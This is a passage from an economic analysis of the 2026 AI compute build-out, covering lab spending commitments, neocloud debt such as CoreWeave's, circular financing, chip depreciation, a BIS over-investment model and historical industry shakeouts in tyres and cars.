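A single mistake of this size need not bankrupt the lab. If revenue keeps doubling and the lab adds no more capacity, revenue catches up with the $60 billion bill in about seven months, and the losses by then total roughly $6 billion. The lab would be in much more trouble if growth stopped, or if it had already ordered the following year's capacity based on the same forecast.

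Amodei gave a harsher example based on Anthropic's growth. The company began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue after growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order compute costing the same amount. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The order would use up all the expected revenue, leaving no room for a shortfall. With the proportions in his other example, revenue could fall a third short before compute cost more than the lab earned.

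An ordinary margin would not cover the other error he described, growth that arrives a year late. The lab would owe $1 trillion a year when its revenue was running at $100 billion a year. Even if revenue then grew tenfold over the next year at a steady rate, the lab would take in only about $390 billion that year.

Patel objected that $1 trillion of compute would be worth buying if a competitor was buying it. Amodei granted some gain but replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He said Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest players and accepted that it might not be able to serve all its demand. He also suspected that some other companies had not done the arithmetic, though as their competitor he might be expected to say so.

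A lab still has good reason to order more compute than its middle forecast calls for. If a dollar of compute brings in three dollars when customers use it, an extra dollar's worth is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it is above one in three. Rivalry lowers that threshold to one in four if turning a customer away also loses a dollar of later profit to a competitor. A lab that follows this rule maximises its expected profit but accepts a substantial chance of being unable to pay.

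### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments in the amended prospectus it published in November 2026, before its share listing. Of that total, $70 billion is due within 12 months and $448 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. The largest commitments are about $161 billion in equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion for Amazon.

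Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. CNA reported in September that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion either could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use. The main exception was the agreement with xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, because Anthropic could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice. But the $895.4 billion excludes another $125–150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar commitment.

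The commitments cover nearly two decades, so comparing their total with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is. The company owes $70 billion over the next 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion annualised, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay for a year even if growth stopped. After that, the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Covering them in Amodei's proportions would take $174 billion of annual revenue, roughly two and a half times the third-quarter rate.

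Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion but an operating loss of only $567 million. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion that can be exchanged for shares worth $1 billion at the time, and the share price then triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion. Accounting rules require the company to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

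The charge for these notes and similar instruments was $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It was $94 billion over the first nine months, so about $22 billion came in the third quarter. The charge rose because Anthropic became more valuable. The operating loss excludes this charge but includes another non-cash item, $2 billion for a donation-matching programme. Without that $2 billion, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

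OpenAI's losses come much more from running the business. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that it lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, while Anthropic's operating loss includes such pay, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026). The table puts both companies' losses on the same basis, though Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cautions that the companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

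| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6bn | about $13.5bn |
| Funds at the end of September | about $132bn | more than $130bn |
| Commitments to the end of 2030 | $448bn | about $750bn |

OpenAI's commitments average more than $180 billion a year. In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. The article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), attributes the stall largely to a weak reception for the model GPT-6.2. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the figures (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

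Two flat months after a quarter of 50% growth don't establish a trend. But Axios cites a report that in the spring OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could fund future compute contracts if revenue didn't accelerate.

### How much revenue would be enough

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), discusses several estimates of what the whole build-out must earn. By 2030, companies would need $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue to justify their spending, five to six times what they make now. Bernstein and Cummings themselves calculate that the hyperscalers would need $13–18 trillion over ten years.

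Estimates like these can start from the payback condition in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, which adds up the yearly cost of replacing equipment, running it and paying investors. Suppose companies have invested $4 trillion and spend $500 billion a year on electricity, staff and maintenance. If the assets last six years on average and capital costs 8% a year, they need revenue of $1.49 trillion a year. This rises to $1.82 trillion if the assets last only four years, or to $1.65 trillion if they last six years but capital costs 12%. With both changes, the same data centres need $1.98 trillion a year, a third more than in the first case.

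Bernstein and Cummings also list taxes and the path of revenue among their judgement calls. The path matters because investors who wait longer for their money need more of it. Investors who put in $1,000 and want 10% a year need equal payments of $163 a year for ten years. If the payments instead start small and grow 20% a year, they need $72 in the first year and $372 in the tenth. A figure for 2030 therefore depends on how much revenue the forecaster expects before and after that year.

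The agreement between the estimates is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters likely started from the same announced spending plans. If revenue disappoints in 2028, companies may also build less than planned and so need less revenue in 2030, although they will still owe whatever they have already signed for.

A five- or sixfold increase in four years requires growth of 50–57% a year. Anthropic grew 47% in a single quarter, so the pace is not absurd, but the whole sector would have to sustain it from a much larger base. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but too late to justify the investment. A company with payments due may fail before those profits arrive.

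The data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50% to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. That revenue would be five to seven times the third-quarter rate. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and PitchBook put Anthropic's at about 44% in the second quarter. If it fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's value would drop by at least 70%, so a price war could leave the valuation unjustified even if sales grew as planned.

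### Forecasts that proved too low

Anthropic has repeatedly underestimated its own growth. In October 2025 it projected revenue of $26 billion by the end of 2026 (Chivers, 2025, *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*). It met a higher target, $30 billion annualised, eight months early, and announced in May 2026 that it had passed $47 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that the company was on course to break even in two years, but it made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about half a year after that report.

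For most of 2026, Anthropic grew faster than even the tenfold annual rate that Amodei thought too risky to plan for. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in annualised revenue in January would have earned about $10.7 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic earned $17 billion. Because it had planned cautiously, it also ran out of compute. Its growth has now slowed to 47% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year, so ordering compute for another tenfold year would now look reckless.

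OpenAI, by contrast, had already missed internal revenue and user targets before the fourth-quarter shortfall. When customers switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's forecast turns out too high and Anthropic's too low, even if the total is exactly as expected. An investor who owned both labs could ignore this switching.

Labs that forecast the total market correctly can still buy too much compute between them if each overestimates its own share. Suppose customers will spend $200 billion and two labs each expect to win 60% of it. Together they order enough compute for $240 billion of sales. The lab that does better may rent some of the other's spare compute, but the weaker lab still owes its suppliers the full amount, and some of those suppliers have borrowed against its promise to pay.

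## How debt and cross-investment spread one firm's shortfall

When a lab earns less than it planned, its suppliers may lose income they have already promised to their own lenders. The loss stops at the first company with enough cash to absorb it. How far the loss spreads therefore depends on how much each company has borrowed and on what its lenders can sell if it doesn't repay them.

### Borrowing against chips

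A neocloud borrows money to buy chips and repays the loans with the rent it charges labs and hyperscalers. Suppose one collects $4 billion a year in rent, spends $1 billion on electricity, staff and other running costs, and pays its lenders $2 billion in interest and repayments. That leaves a surplus of $1 billion. If rental prices fall by 35%, its rent drops to $2.6 billion while its running costs and debt payments stay the same, so it is $0.4 billion short.

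The same fall in prices would be harmless to a company with less debt:

| Yearly debt payments | Surplus before the fall | After a 35% fall in prices | Fall the company can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0bn | $1.6bn | 75% |
| $1.0bn | $2.0bn | $0.6bn | 50% |
| $2.0bn | $1.0bn | −$0.4bn | 25% |
| $2.5bn | $0.5bn | −$0.9bn | 12.5% |

Long contracts give some protection. If half of the rent comes from customers who have agreed to a fixed price, the fall in prices affects only the other half, and the neocloud with $2 billion of debt payments keeps a surplus of $0.3 billion. But if a fixed-price customer paying $1 billion a year goes bankrupt, the neocloud has to rent those chips to somebody else at the new price. It then collects $2.95 billion, $50 million less than it needs.

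CoreWeave has grown by borrowing in this way. It raised a $2.3 billion loan against its chips in 2023, then borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in March 2026, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* reports that it owed $46.8 billion at the end of September 2026. Lenders can claim against the whole company for $41.6 billion of that if it doesn't pay. Net interest cost $846 million in the third quarter, about four times CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million. Over nine months the company spent $23.6 billion on capital expenditure and generated $5.6 billion from operations, so it had to find another $2 billion a month. Its liabilities were $87.4 billion and its shareholders' equity was $4 billion, so a fall of less than 5% in the recorded value of its assets would wipe out the equity.

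CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, argued in a memo that the company's order backlog more than covers its debts. Deutsche Bank put the backlog at over $100 billion, about two-thirds of it from customers with investment-grade credit ratings, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. The backlog is good protection against falling prices, but CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, staff and more chips before it can collect the revenue. Analysts expect its capital expenditure to be about $50 billion a year from 2027 to the end of the decade.

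Lenders look closely at which customer's payments will repay a loan. On December 4, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 fell to a price at which a buyer would have earned nearly 18% a year. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reports that investors had been keen the day before to lend the same company $4.35 billion for six years at about three percentage points above the benchmark rate. The chips that serve CoreWeave's contract with Meta secure that loan, so its lenders rely mainly on Meta continuing to pay. If CoreWeave failed, the secured lenders would have first claim on those chips, and bondholders would share what was left.

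### Debt on someone else's books

Hyperscalers can also expand without borrowing in their own names. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes outside companies that build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project.

Suppose a vehicle borrows $8 billion at 7% and plans to repay it over 20 years from a hyperscaler's rent, at about $755 million a year. If the hyperscaler uses an exit clause after five years, the vehicle still owes $6.9 billion and needs a new tenant, probably when other tenants are leaving too. The hyperscaler may have promised to cover some of the vehicle's loss, which would mean it had a debt from the start. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that such structures can hide how much a company has borrowed. The BIS report adds that companies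 disclose the terms poorly and that some may pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans until they are repaid. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and estimated that they could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The investment firm Carlyle later suggested that private credit might finance about $1 trillion of AI computing, more than half of the assets these funds manage. It advised funds to limit their exposure before the build-out accelerates further.

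On average, AI companies paid private lenders 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with the very high share prices of AI companies, and conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both could be right, because shareholders benefit from a small chance of an enormous profit and lenders don't, so a company can be very valuable and still be an average risk to lend to.

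### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Circular financing ties a supplier's finances to its customer's in several ways. Suppose a chip company invests $2 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $6 billion and spends all $8 billion on the chip company's products. While business is good, the chip company reports $8 billion of sales and owns a stake that is rising in value. If the neocloud fails, the chip company loses its $2 billion investment as well as the next year's orders, whereas a supplier that hadn't invested would lose only the orders.

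Nvidia has this kind of relationship with CoreWeave. It invested in the company, sells it chips and has agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in October that he was optimistic CoreWeave wouldn't need this help. Nvidia's profits make the promise believable, but CoreWeave is most likely to need it when demand for AI computing is weak, and Nvidia would then be selling fewer chips too.

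A single promise to buy computing can also support several other deals. Quartz describes how a customer's commitment can appear in a cloud company's backlog, then support a neocloud's lease and a loan. An investor who treats the backlog, the lease and the loan as separate signs of strength counts the same promise three times. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $22 billion to CoreWeave. If OpenAI couldn't pay, CoreWeave's lenders would be affected even though they had never lent to OpenAI.

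According to the BIS report, circular deals make up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and future revenue. These deals can also help, because a supplier that has money and knows the market can keep a sound customer in business when banks won't lend to it. Circular financing can therefore make a failure more or less likely, depending on how strong the supplier is at the time.

### From a missed payment to a fire sale

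The neocloud that is $0.4 billion short can use its savings, sell new shares or ask its lenders for more time. Lenders who expect prices to recover may agree, because a borrower that pays late is often worth more to them than used chips. Lenders who expect prices to stay low may take the chips and sell them.

Suppose the chips cost $10 billion and the lenders are still owed $7 billion. Before prices fell, the chips earned $3 billion a year after running costs. They now earn $1.6 billion, 47% less, so a buyer who expects the new prices to last might pay about $5.3 billion. But the natural buyers are other neoclouds and labs, and the same fall in prices has left them short of money. If the lenders have to accept a further 25% discount in a fire sale, they get $4 billion, or 57 cents for each dollar they are owed. The neocloud's shareholders and unsecured bondholders get nothing from the chips.

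The sale can then damage companies that had no dealings with the failed one. Other lenders that hold similar chips as security now know the chips are worth less, so they may refuse to renew loans. The new owner paid $4 billion for equipment that cost its rivals $10 billion, so it can profit at rents that would bankrupt them. Chip companies have to compete with their own used products. Each of these effects pushes rents or resale prices down further.

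### How long chips keep their value

The dispute over how long AI chips stay useful matters to this chain because lenders rely on the chips' resale value. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that more than half of the capital spending has gone on servers and specialised chips that become obsolete in a few years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* also argues that AI chips have short useful lives, and concludes that, unlike the telecoms bust, an AI bust would not leave cheap equipment that new competitors could use for long.

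Part of the dispute is about how to account for the cost of the chips. If the neocloud spreads the $10 billion cost over six years, it records $1.67 billion of it each year and an operating profit of $1.33 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, it records an operating loss of $0.33 billion. Its cash is the same in both cases. An optimistic assumption about how long the chips will last can't bankrupt a company by itself, but it can lead people to lend to a business that won't earn enough to replace its equipment.

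Lenders' risk depends on whether the borrower repays the loan faster than the chips lose value. The table assumes that the neocloud borrows $7 billion at 10% interest and repays $2 billion a year, and that the chips' value falls by a constant amount each year.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Value if chips last six years | Value if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.7bn | $8.3bn | $6.7bn |
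| 2 | $4.3bn | $6.7bn | $3.3bn |
| 3 | $2.7bn | $5.0bn | 0 |

The lenders could recover the full loan at any point if the chips last six years, but if the chips last three, the collateral is worth less than the loan by the end of the second year.

A chip can become obsolete long before it stops working. An owner with spare electricity should keep an old chip running for as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, but an owner without any has to consider what a newer chip could earn with the same power. Suppose a hall of old chips would earn $400 million a year for five more years, or $2 billion in total. New chips in the same hall would cost $2 billion and earn $1 billion a year, leaving $3 billion over the same five years. The owner should replace the old chips even though they are still profitable.

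Chips therefore stay useful for less time when electricity is scarce and for longer when chips themselves are scarce. In 2026 chips were so scarce that Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates for extra computing, which suggests that old chips were still valuable. This offers lenders little reassurance, because they would need to sell the chips in a bust, after the shortage had ended.

### A model of the boom and the bust

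*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), by an economist at the BIS, combines these mechanisms in a model where firms compete for a few dominant positions. Every firm's investment advances the technology, but a handful of winners take most of the revenue. A firm can commit early to get a head start and can pay with debt or circular deals. If AI proves less productive than the firms hoped, revenue falls short, financing dries up and indebted firms have to sell specialised equipment at a discount.

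Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In a deliberately cautious baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient level. If demand is less elastic, they invest about three times the efficient level. The benchmark is the benefit to society, a stricter test than the sector's joint profit.

These results also weaken the argument that the race is necessary, since two-thirds of the baseline spending would be worthwhile without it. But they don't show who would pay for that investment if no firm feared its rivals.

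Demand is elastic if customers buy a lot more when prices fall. Suppose the sector doubles its capacity. If it can sell all of it by cutting prices by a third, total revenue rises by a third, but if it has to cut prices by half, revenue stays the same. With less elastic demand, extra capacity soon adds little value, but each firm can still gain by taking customers from the others.

The model also implies that a larger boom is both more likely to disappoint and more damaging when it does, as Rungcharoenkitkul explains in The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*. To see why, suppose that every $1 trillion of investment needs $300 billion of revenue a year, and that annual AI revenue is equally likely to be $300 billion, $600 billion or $900 billion.

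| Total investment | Revenue needed each year | Chance of a shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $300bn | None | None |
| $2tn | $600bn | 1 in 3 | $300bn |
| $3tn | $900bn | 2 in 3 | $600bn |

This example leaves out how investment improves the technology and so raises revenue. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, investment does advance the technology, but a bigger build-out still needs higher productivity to pay for itself. Debt makes the result worse because it increases losses from fire sales. Competition also favours risky financing, because a firm that borrows can build sooner than one that waits for its own profits.

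The BIS report applied the model to total AI capital expenditure of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. In its adverse scenario, AI's productivity is half what firms expected, some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs break up, and indebted firms hold fire sales. The surplus left after investment and debt payments shrinks as firms commit more, and can become negative.

Rungcharoenkitkul also analysed the network of financial ties between AI companies and found that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially if the network is concentrated. Suppose a lab with five suppliers fails owing $10 billion, and each supplier can survive a loss of $3 billion. If the lab owes each supplier $2 billion, they all survive. If it owes everything to one supplier, that supplier fails and passes $7 billion of losses to its own creditors. Spreading the debt doesn't always help, because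 if the lab owed $20 billion in equal shares, each supplier would lose $4 billion and all five would fail.

The amount of over-investment is much less certain than its existence. The estimate doubles when demand becomes less elastic, and nobody yet knows how elastic demand for AI will be once prices have fallen much further. The model also assumes that a few winners take most of the revenue, so the true figure could be lower if several labs can earn good profits, as they might. Undisclosed deals could make the network more fragile than the public data suggest, or less fragile if they include guarantees from strong companies. The estimate of damage also assumes that AI falls short of expectations. If AI turns out to be productive enough, firms can repay their lenders even if they have over-invested.

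### What happened in autumn 2026

Investors began to worry about several of these links at once in October. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue at the end of September was about $50 billion, although the press had widely reported $68 billion. A source told CNBC that the higher figure included revenue belonging to OpenAI's partners, according to UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data*. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell, although no customer had left.

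The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, then rose to a record. On October 15 it briefly reached 11.9% of the insured amount per year, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). Bloomberg reported that this price implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years.

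That probability depends on how much bondholders are assumed to recover in a default. If they recover 40 cents on the dollar, an insurer loses 60 cents, so a premium of 11.9% implies a default risk of nearly 20% a year and over 60% across five years. If they recover only 20 cents, the same premium implies a five-year risk of a little over half. Insurers also charge extra for taking the risk, so the true probability is probably lower than either figure. In late November, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

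Stronger companies also came under strain. In the same October week, the annual cost of insuring debt reached about 2.9% for Oracle and 4.2% for SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* reports that in November the cost for CoreWeave rose to a record 12.9%, while Nvidia's rose 76% in a month, though only to about 1.4%. CoreWeave's shares nearly halved between mid-October and late November, and some AI companies withdrew planned share listings.

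Anthropic went ahead with its own listing and raised a record $81.3 billion, but the shares then traded below the offer price. The listing showed that investors were still willing to fund a frontier lab on that scale during a sell-off. Money from selling shares also makes a lab less fragile because the lab never has to repay it. The later fall in the share price hurt the new shareholders, but Anthropic kept the money. But if it sells shares again at a lower price, it will have to give up more of the company for each dollar, and other labs may find it harder to list.

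The next sell-off came on December 4, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell by around 8% in morning trading and CoreWeave by more than 11%. SoftBank fell by as much as 10%. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that OpenAI had already lowered its fundraising plans from at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation was still well above the $852 billion at which OpenAI was valued earlier in the year.

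The pattern fits the fragility argument, since bad news about one lab hurt its suppliers and investors, and the most indebted supplier suffered most. But much of it could also have happened without any lending or investment between the companies. If OpenAI's figures persuaded investors that demand for AI was weaker than they had thought, every company selling chips or computing would lose value. Showing that losses spread through contracts would require finding a supplier that was in trouble because a customer hadn't paid. The losses also had other causes. Huang's Senate testimony and a likely delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing were putting pressure on its shares, and Chinese competitors were releasing strong models.

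Lenders became choosier but kept lending to the sector. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion between October 29 and late November, and CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply against Meta's contract. This was not yet a financial failure in which lenders withdraw from sound and unsound companies alike.

Fear of default can make default more likely for a company that depends on new loans, even if its customers keep paying. Most of CoreWeave's bonds pay a fixed rate, so a fall in their price doesn't raise the interest on money it has already borrowed. But borrowing another $10 billion at 17% instead of 9.75% would cost it an extra $725 million a year, more than three times its operating income in the third quarter.

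### Whether the wider economy could absorb a bust

The best reason to expect that a bust would be contained is that the biggest spenders have other businesses. Goldman Sachs estimated that hyperscalers issued $296 billion of debt in 2026. At 6% interest, that debt costs about $18 billion a year, while the five companies' operations generated $542.9 billion in nine months. Income from search advertising, online shopping and office software would still cover the interest if AI revenue disappointed. For this reason, The Economist concluded that the financial system could probably withstand a bust.

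Some hyperscalers are riskier borrowers than others. Oracle's debt costs far more to insure than Amazon's or Microsoft's, and rating agencies rate it BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. If they cut it below investment grade, funds that may own only investment-grade bonds would have to sell Oracle's.

 In November, insuring Oracle's debt cost about twice as much as insuring Nvidia's.

Private credit funds also have some protection. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending, and most funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, so investors can't all withdraw at once. This is partly why the researchers judged the risks to financial stability moderate in January. But according to the BIS report published later in the year, funds open to ordinary savers have faced so many withdrawal requests that some have had to sell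 assets.

BIS officials have since sounded more worried. Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026) reports that in September the bank's head, Pablo Hernández de Cos, said AI's rapid rise was creating new risks to financial stability. His warning is compatible with the January view that the boom's future depended on whether AI companies met very high earnings expectations. Companies have also borrowed much more since January.

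Even if banks and funds survive, a bust could cause a recession. Aldasoro and colleagues compared past investment booms in several countries and found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when the booms ended. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy. American households now hold more of their wealth in shares than they did then, so a fall in AI share prices could cut their spending by more.

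Cutting spending is the hyperscalers' best defence, but it would hurt their suppliers. If the five largest cut their forecast 2026 budget of $801 billion by a quarter, they would save about $200 billion a year and could soon have plenty of spare cash again. Chip companies, builders and equipment makers would lose that much in sales. The BIS report singles out the engineering and construction contractors, many of which have weak finances and would struggle to replace the work.

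## How new industries lose most of their firms, and which survive

In many new industries the number of firms falls steeply while sales are still growing. Economists call this a shakeout, and it can happen without a financial bust. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, counted 157 American tyre makers in 1917, 278 in 1922 and 122 in 1929. Output grew strongly between 1922 and 1929, even as the number of firms fell by more than half. By 1950 there were 49.

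Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, counted 272 car makers in the United States in 1909 and nine in 1941. IEEE Spectrum's *The Day the U.S. TV Industry Died* gives 31 American television makers in 1948. The number rose to about 90 within a few years, but by the early 1990s Zenith was the last large American-owned maker, partly because of Japanese competition. The number of penicillin makers peaked at about 30 in the early 1950s and then fell by more than half.

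If AI follows the same path, some labs and neoclouds will close or sell themselves even if the sector's total revenue meets every forecast. A run of failures would therefore be weak evidence that the race caused over-investment.

### Why firms enter when most will fail

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, describe an industry in which small firms wait for a breakthrough that would let them produce cheaply on a large scale. If nothing else changes while it waits, a small firm is worth

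(yearly profit while small + chance of a breakthrough × value once large) / (interest rate + chance of a breakthrough)

Suppose a firm loses $20 million a year, has a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year and would be worth $400 million after one. At an interest rate of 10%, the firm is worth (−20 + 40)/0.2, or $100 million, before the breakthrough. Entering makes sense even though the average wait for a breakthrough is ten years.

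Now suppose several rivals make their breakthroughs first, so that one more large firm would be worth only $150 million. The same calculation gives minus $25 million, so the firm should close, even though its research is going no worse than before, and even if it has no debt and the industry's sales are at a record high.

In Beraja and Buera's model, the shakeout is sharpest when large firms have an enormous advantage over small ones. Many firms then enter at around the same time, purely for the chance of becoming large, and the rest leave quickly once a few have succeeded. If size gives little advantage, the number of firms barely changes.

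### Three explanations

Economists disagree about what gives large firms their advantage. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, attribute it to a single invention that raises the efficient size of a firm. If customers buy a million tyres a year and an efficient firm makes 10,000, the market has room for 100 firms. If a new machine raises the efficient size to 50,000, it has room for only 20, unless sales grow fivefold. They suggest that the invention in the tyre industry was the Banbury mixer, a machine patented in 1916 that mixes rubber with chemicals. If they are right, the survivors should be the firms that mastered the invention.

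Utterback and Suárez (1993) attributed shakeouts to the arrival of a dominant design, a version of the product that everyone comes to accept as standard. AcaWiki's *Innovation, competition, and industry structure* describes how a new kind of product attracts many firms, a dominant design appears, and most of the firms then leave. Before the design settles, a newcomer can win with a better idea, and firms avoid buying specialised machinery because it might become obsolete. Afterwards, firms compete on how cheaply they can make the standard product. We would therefore expect research to shift from products to production methods at about the time the shakeout begins.

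Steven Klepper's 1996 explanation doesn't depend on a special event. An improvement that saves $1 per unit is worth $1 million to a firm that sells a million units and $4 million to one that sells four million, but both spend the same amount to discover it. The larger firm therefore does more research, which makes it more profitable and lets it grow further.

Suppose that spending r dollars on research lowers the cost of each unit by a√r, where a measures how productive the firm's research is. A firm that sells q units then has a net gain of aq√r − r. It should keep spending until another dollar of research saves exactly one dollar, which happens at r = (aq/2)², so a firm that sells twice as much should spend four times as much on research. The table assumes that a is 0.002.

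| Units sold | Research spending | Saving per unit | Saving per unit, minus the cost of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1m | $2 | $1 |
| 2 million | $4m | $4 | $2 |
| 4 million | $16m | $8 | $4 |

If each unit would cost $20 to make without research but sells for $18.50, the smallest firm loses 50 cents a unit, the middle one makes 50 cents and the largest makes $2.50. The largest firm has the most reason to expand. If its extra output pushes the price down to $17.50, the middle firm starts losing money too.

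Small firms in Klepper's model get every improvement free one period later, but by then the leaders have made new ones, so copying doesn't save them. A small firm can survive, though, if it is better at research. If the smallest firm's research were twice as productive, it would gain $4 a unit after research costs, as much as a firm of ordinary skill four times its size. So Klepper expected a firm's background to matter as well as its age.

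### Testing the explanations on tyres

Buenstorf and Klepper checked all three explanations against 12,610 American tyre-related patents. The patents suggest that the Banbury mixer didn't decide which firms survived. If it had, tyre makers should have rushed to develop improvements to it, but only 17 of the patents mentioned Banbury, and the inventor held 15 of those. The mixer's manufacturer sold it to any tyre company and helped buyers fit it into their factories, so owning one gave nobody much of a lead. The leading companies were also far larger than efficient production required.

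The dominant-design explanation fits the tyre industry little better. Under that explanation, firms turn to improving production methods after the industry settles on a standard product design. The obvious candidate for that design, the wide, low-pressure balloon tyre, appeared in 1923, just as the number of firms began to fall. But tyre makers' patents on production methods had been rising since 1910 and had overtaken their product patents by 1915.

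Klepper's own explanation did best. It could account for the long decline, but it needed an addition to explain why 249 firms entered between 1917 and 1922. Buenstorf and Klepper attribute this surge to the cord tyre, a longer-lasting design that had only 10% of sales in 1917. Some established firms were slow to adopt it, which gave newcomers an opening. By 1925 nearly all tyres were cords. Firms making them in 1920 had a 52% lower annual exit rate afterwards, but the largest companies benefited most, and the four biggest had 79% of the market by 1931.

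This test favours Klepper's theory more than it appears to, because he was comparing his own theory with its competitors, and he and Buenstorf had already adapted it to tyres. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) made a broader comparison, covering cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, no theory predicted everything. Single innovations rarely stood out from general progress, and industry leaders dominated innovation in all four products. But product innovation increased after the shakeouts began in televisions and penicillin, whereas the dominant-design theory predicts a fall.

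A fourth explanation, which doesn't depend on technology, is that many firms leave because many entered shortly before. When the first firms do surprisingly well, many others follow, and the less able ones find out that they are less able only after they enter. This probably explains part of what happened in tyres, since more than 56% of the firms that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted less than five years. But it can't explain why newcomers that made cord tyres lasted longer than those that didn't.

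Some industries escape a shakeout for decades. The number of American laser makers rose for 35 years because different users needed different kinds of laser, and a firm could survive by making just one. Then one kind became good enough to replace others, and the number of makers halved in ten years. In *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, Klepper presents lasers as an exception that supports the general pattern.

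### Which firms survived

Klepper traced all 725 companies that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. Companies that entered in 1895–1904, in 1905–1909 and after 1909 had similar survival rates until they were about seven years old. By age 15, the earliest entrants' yearly risk of exit was 76% lower than that of the latest entrants, and by age 25 it was 90% lower. If a single event had caused the shakeout, the advantage of early entry should have faded with age, but it grew.

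Background mattered at every age. Nearly half of the entrants had no relevant experience, and they failed at higher rates than three other kinds of company:

- existing firms that moved into cars, especially from carriages, bicycles or engines
- new firms whose founders had run a business in another industry
- new firms whose founders had worked for another car maker

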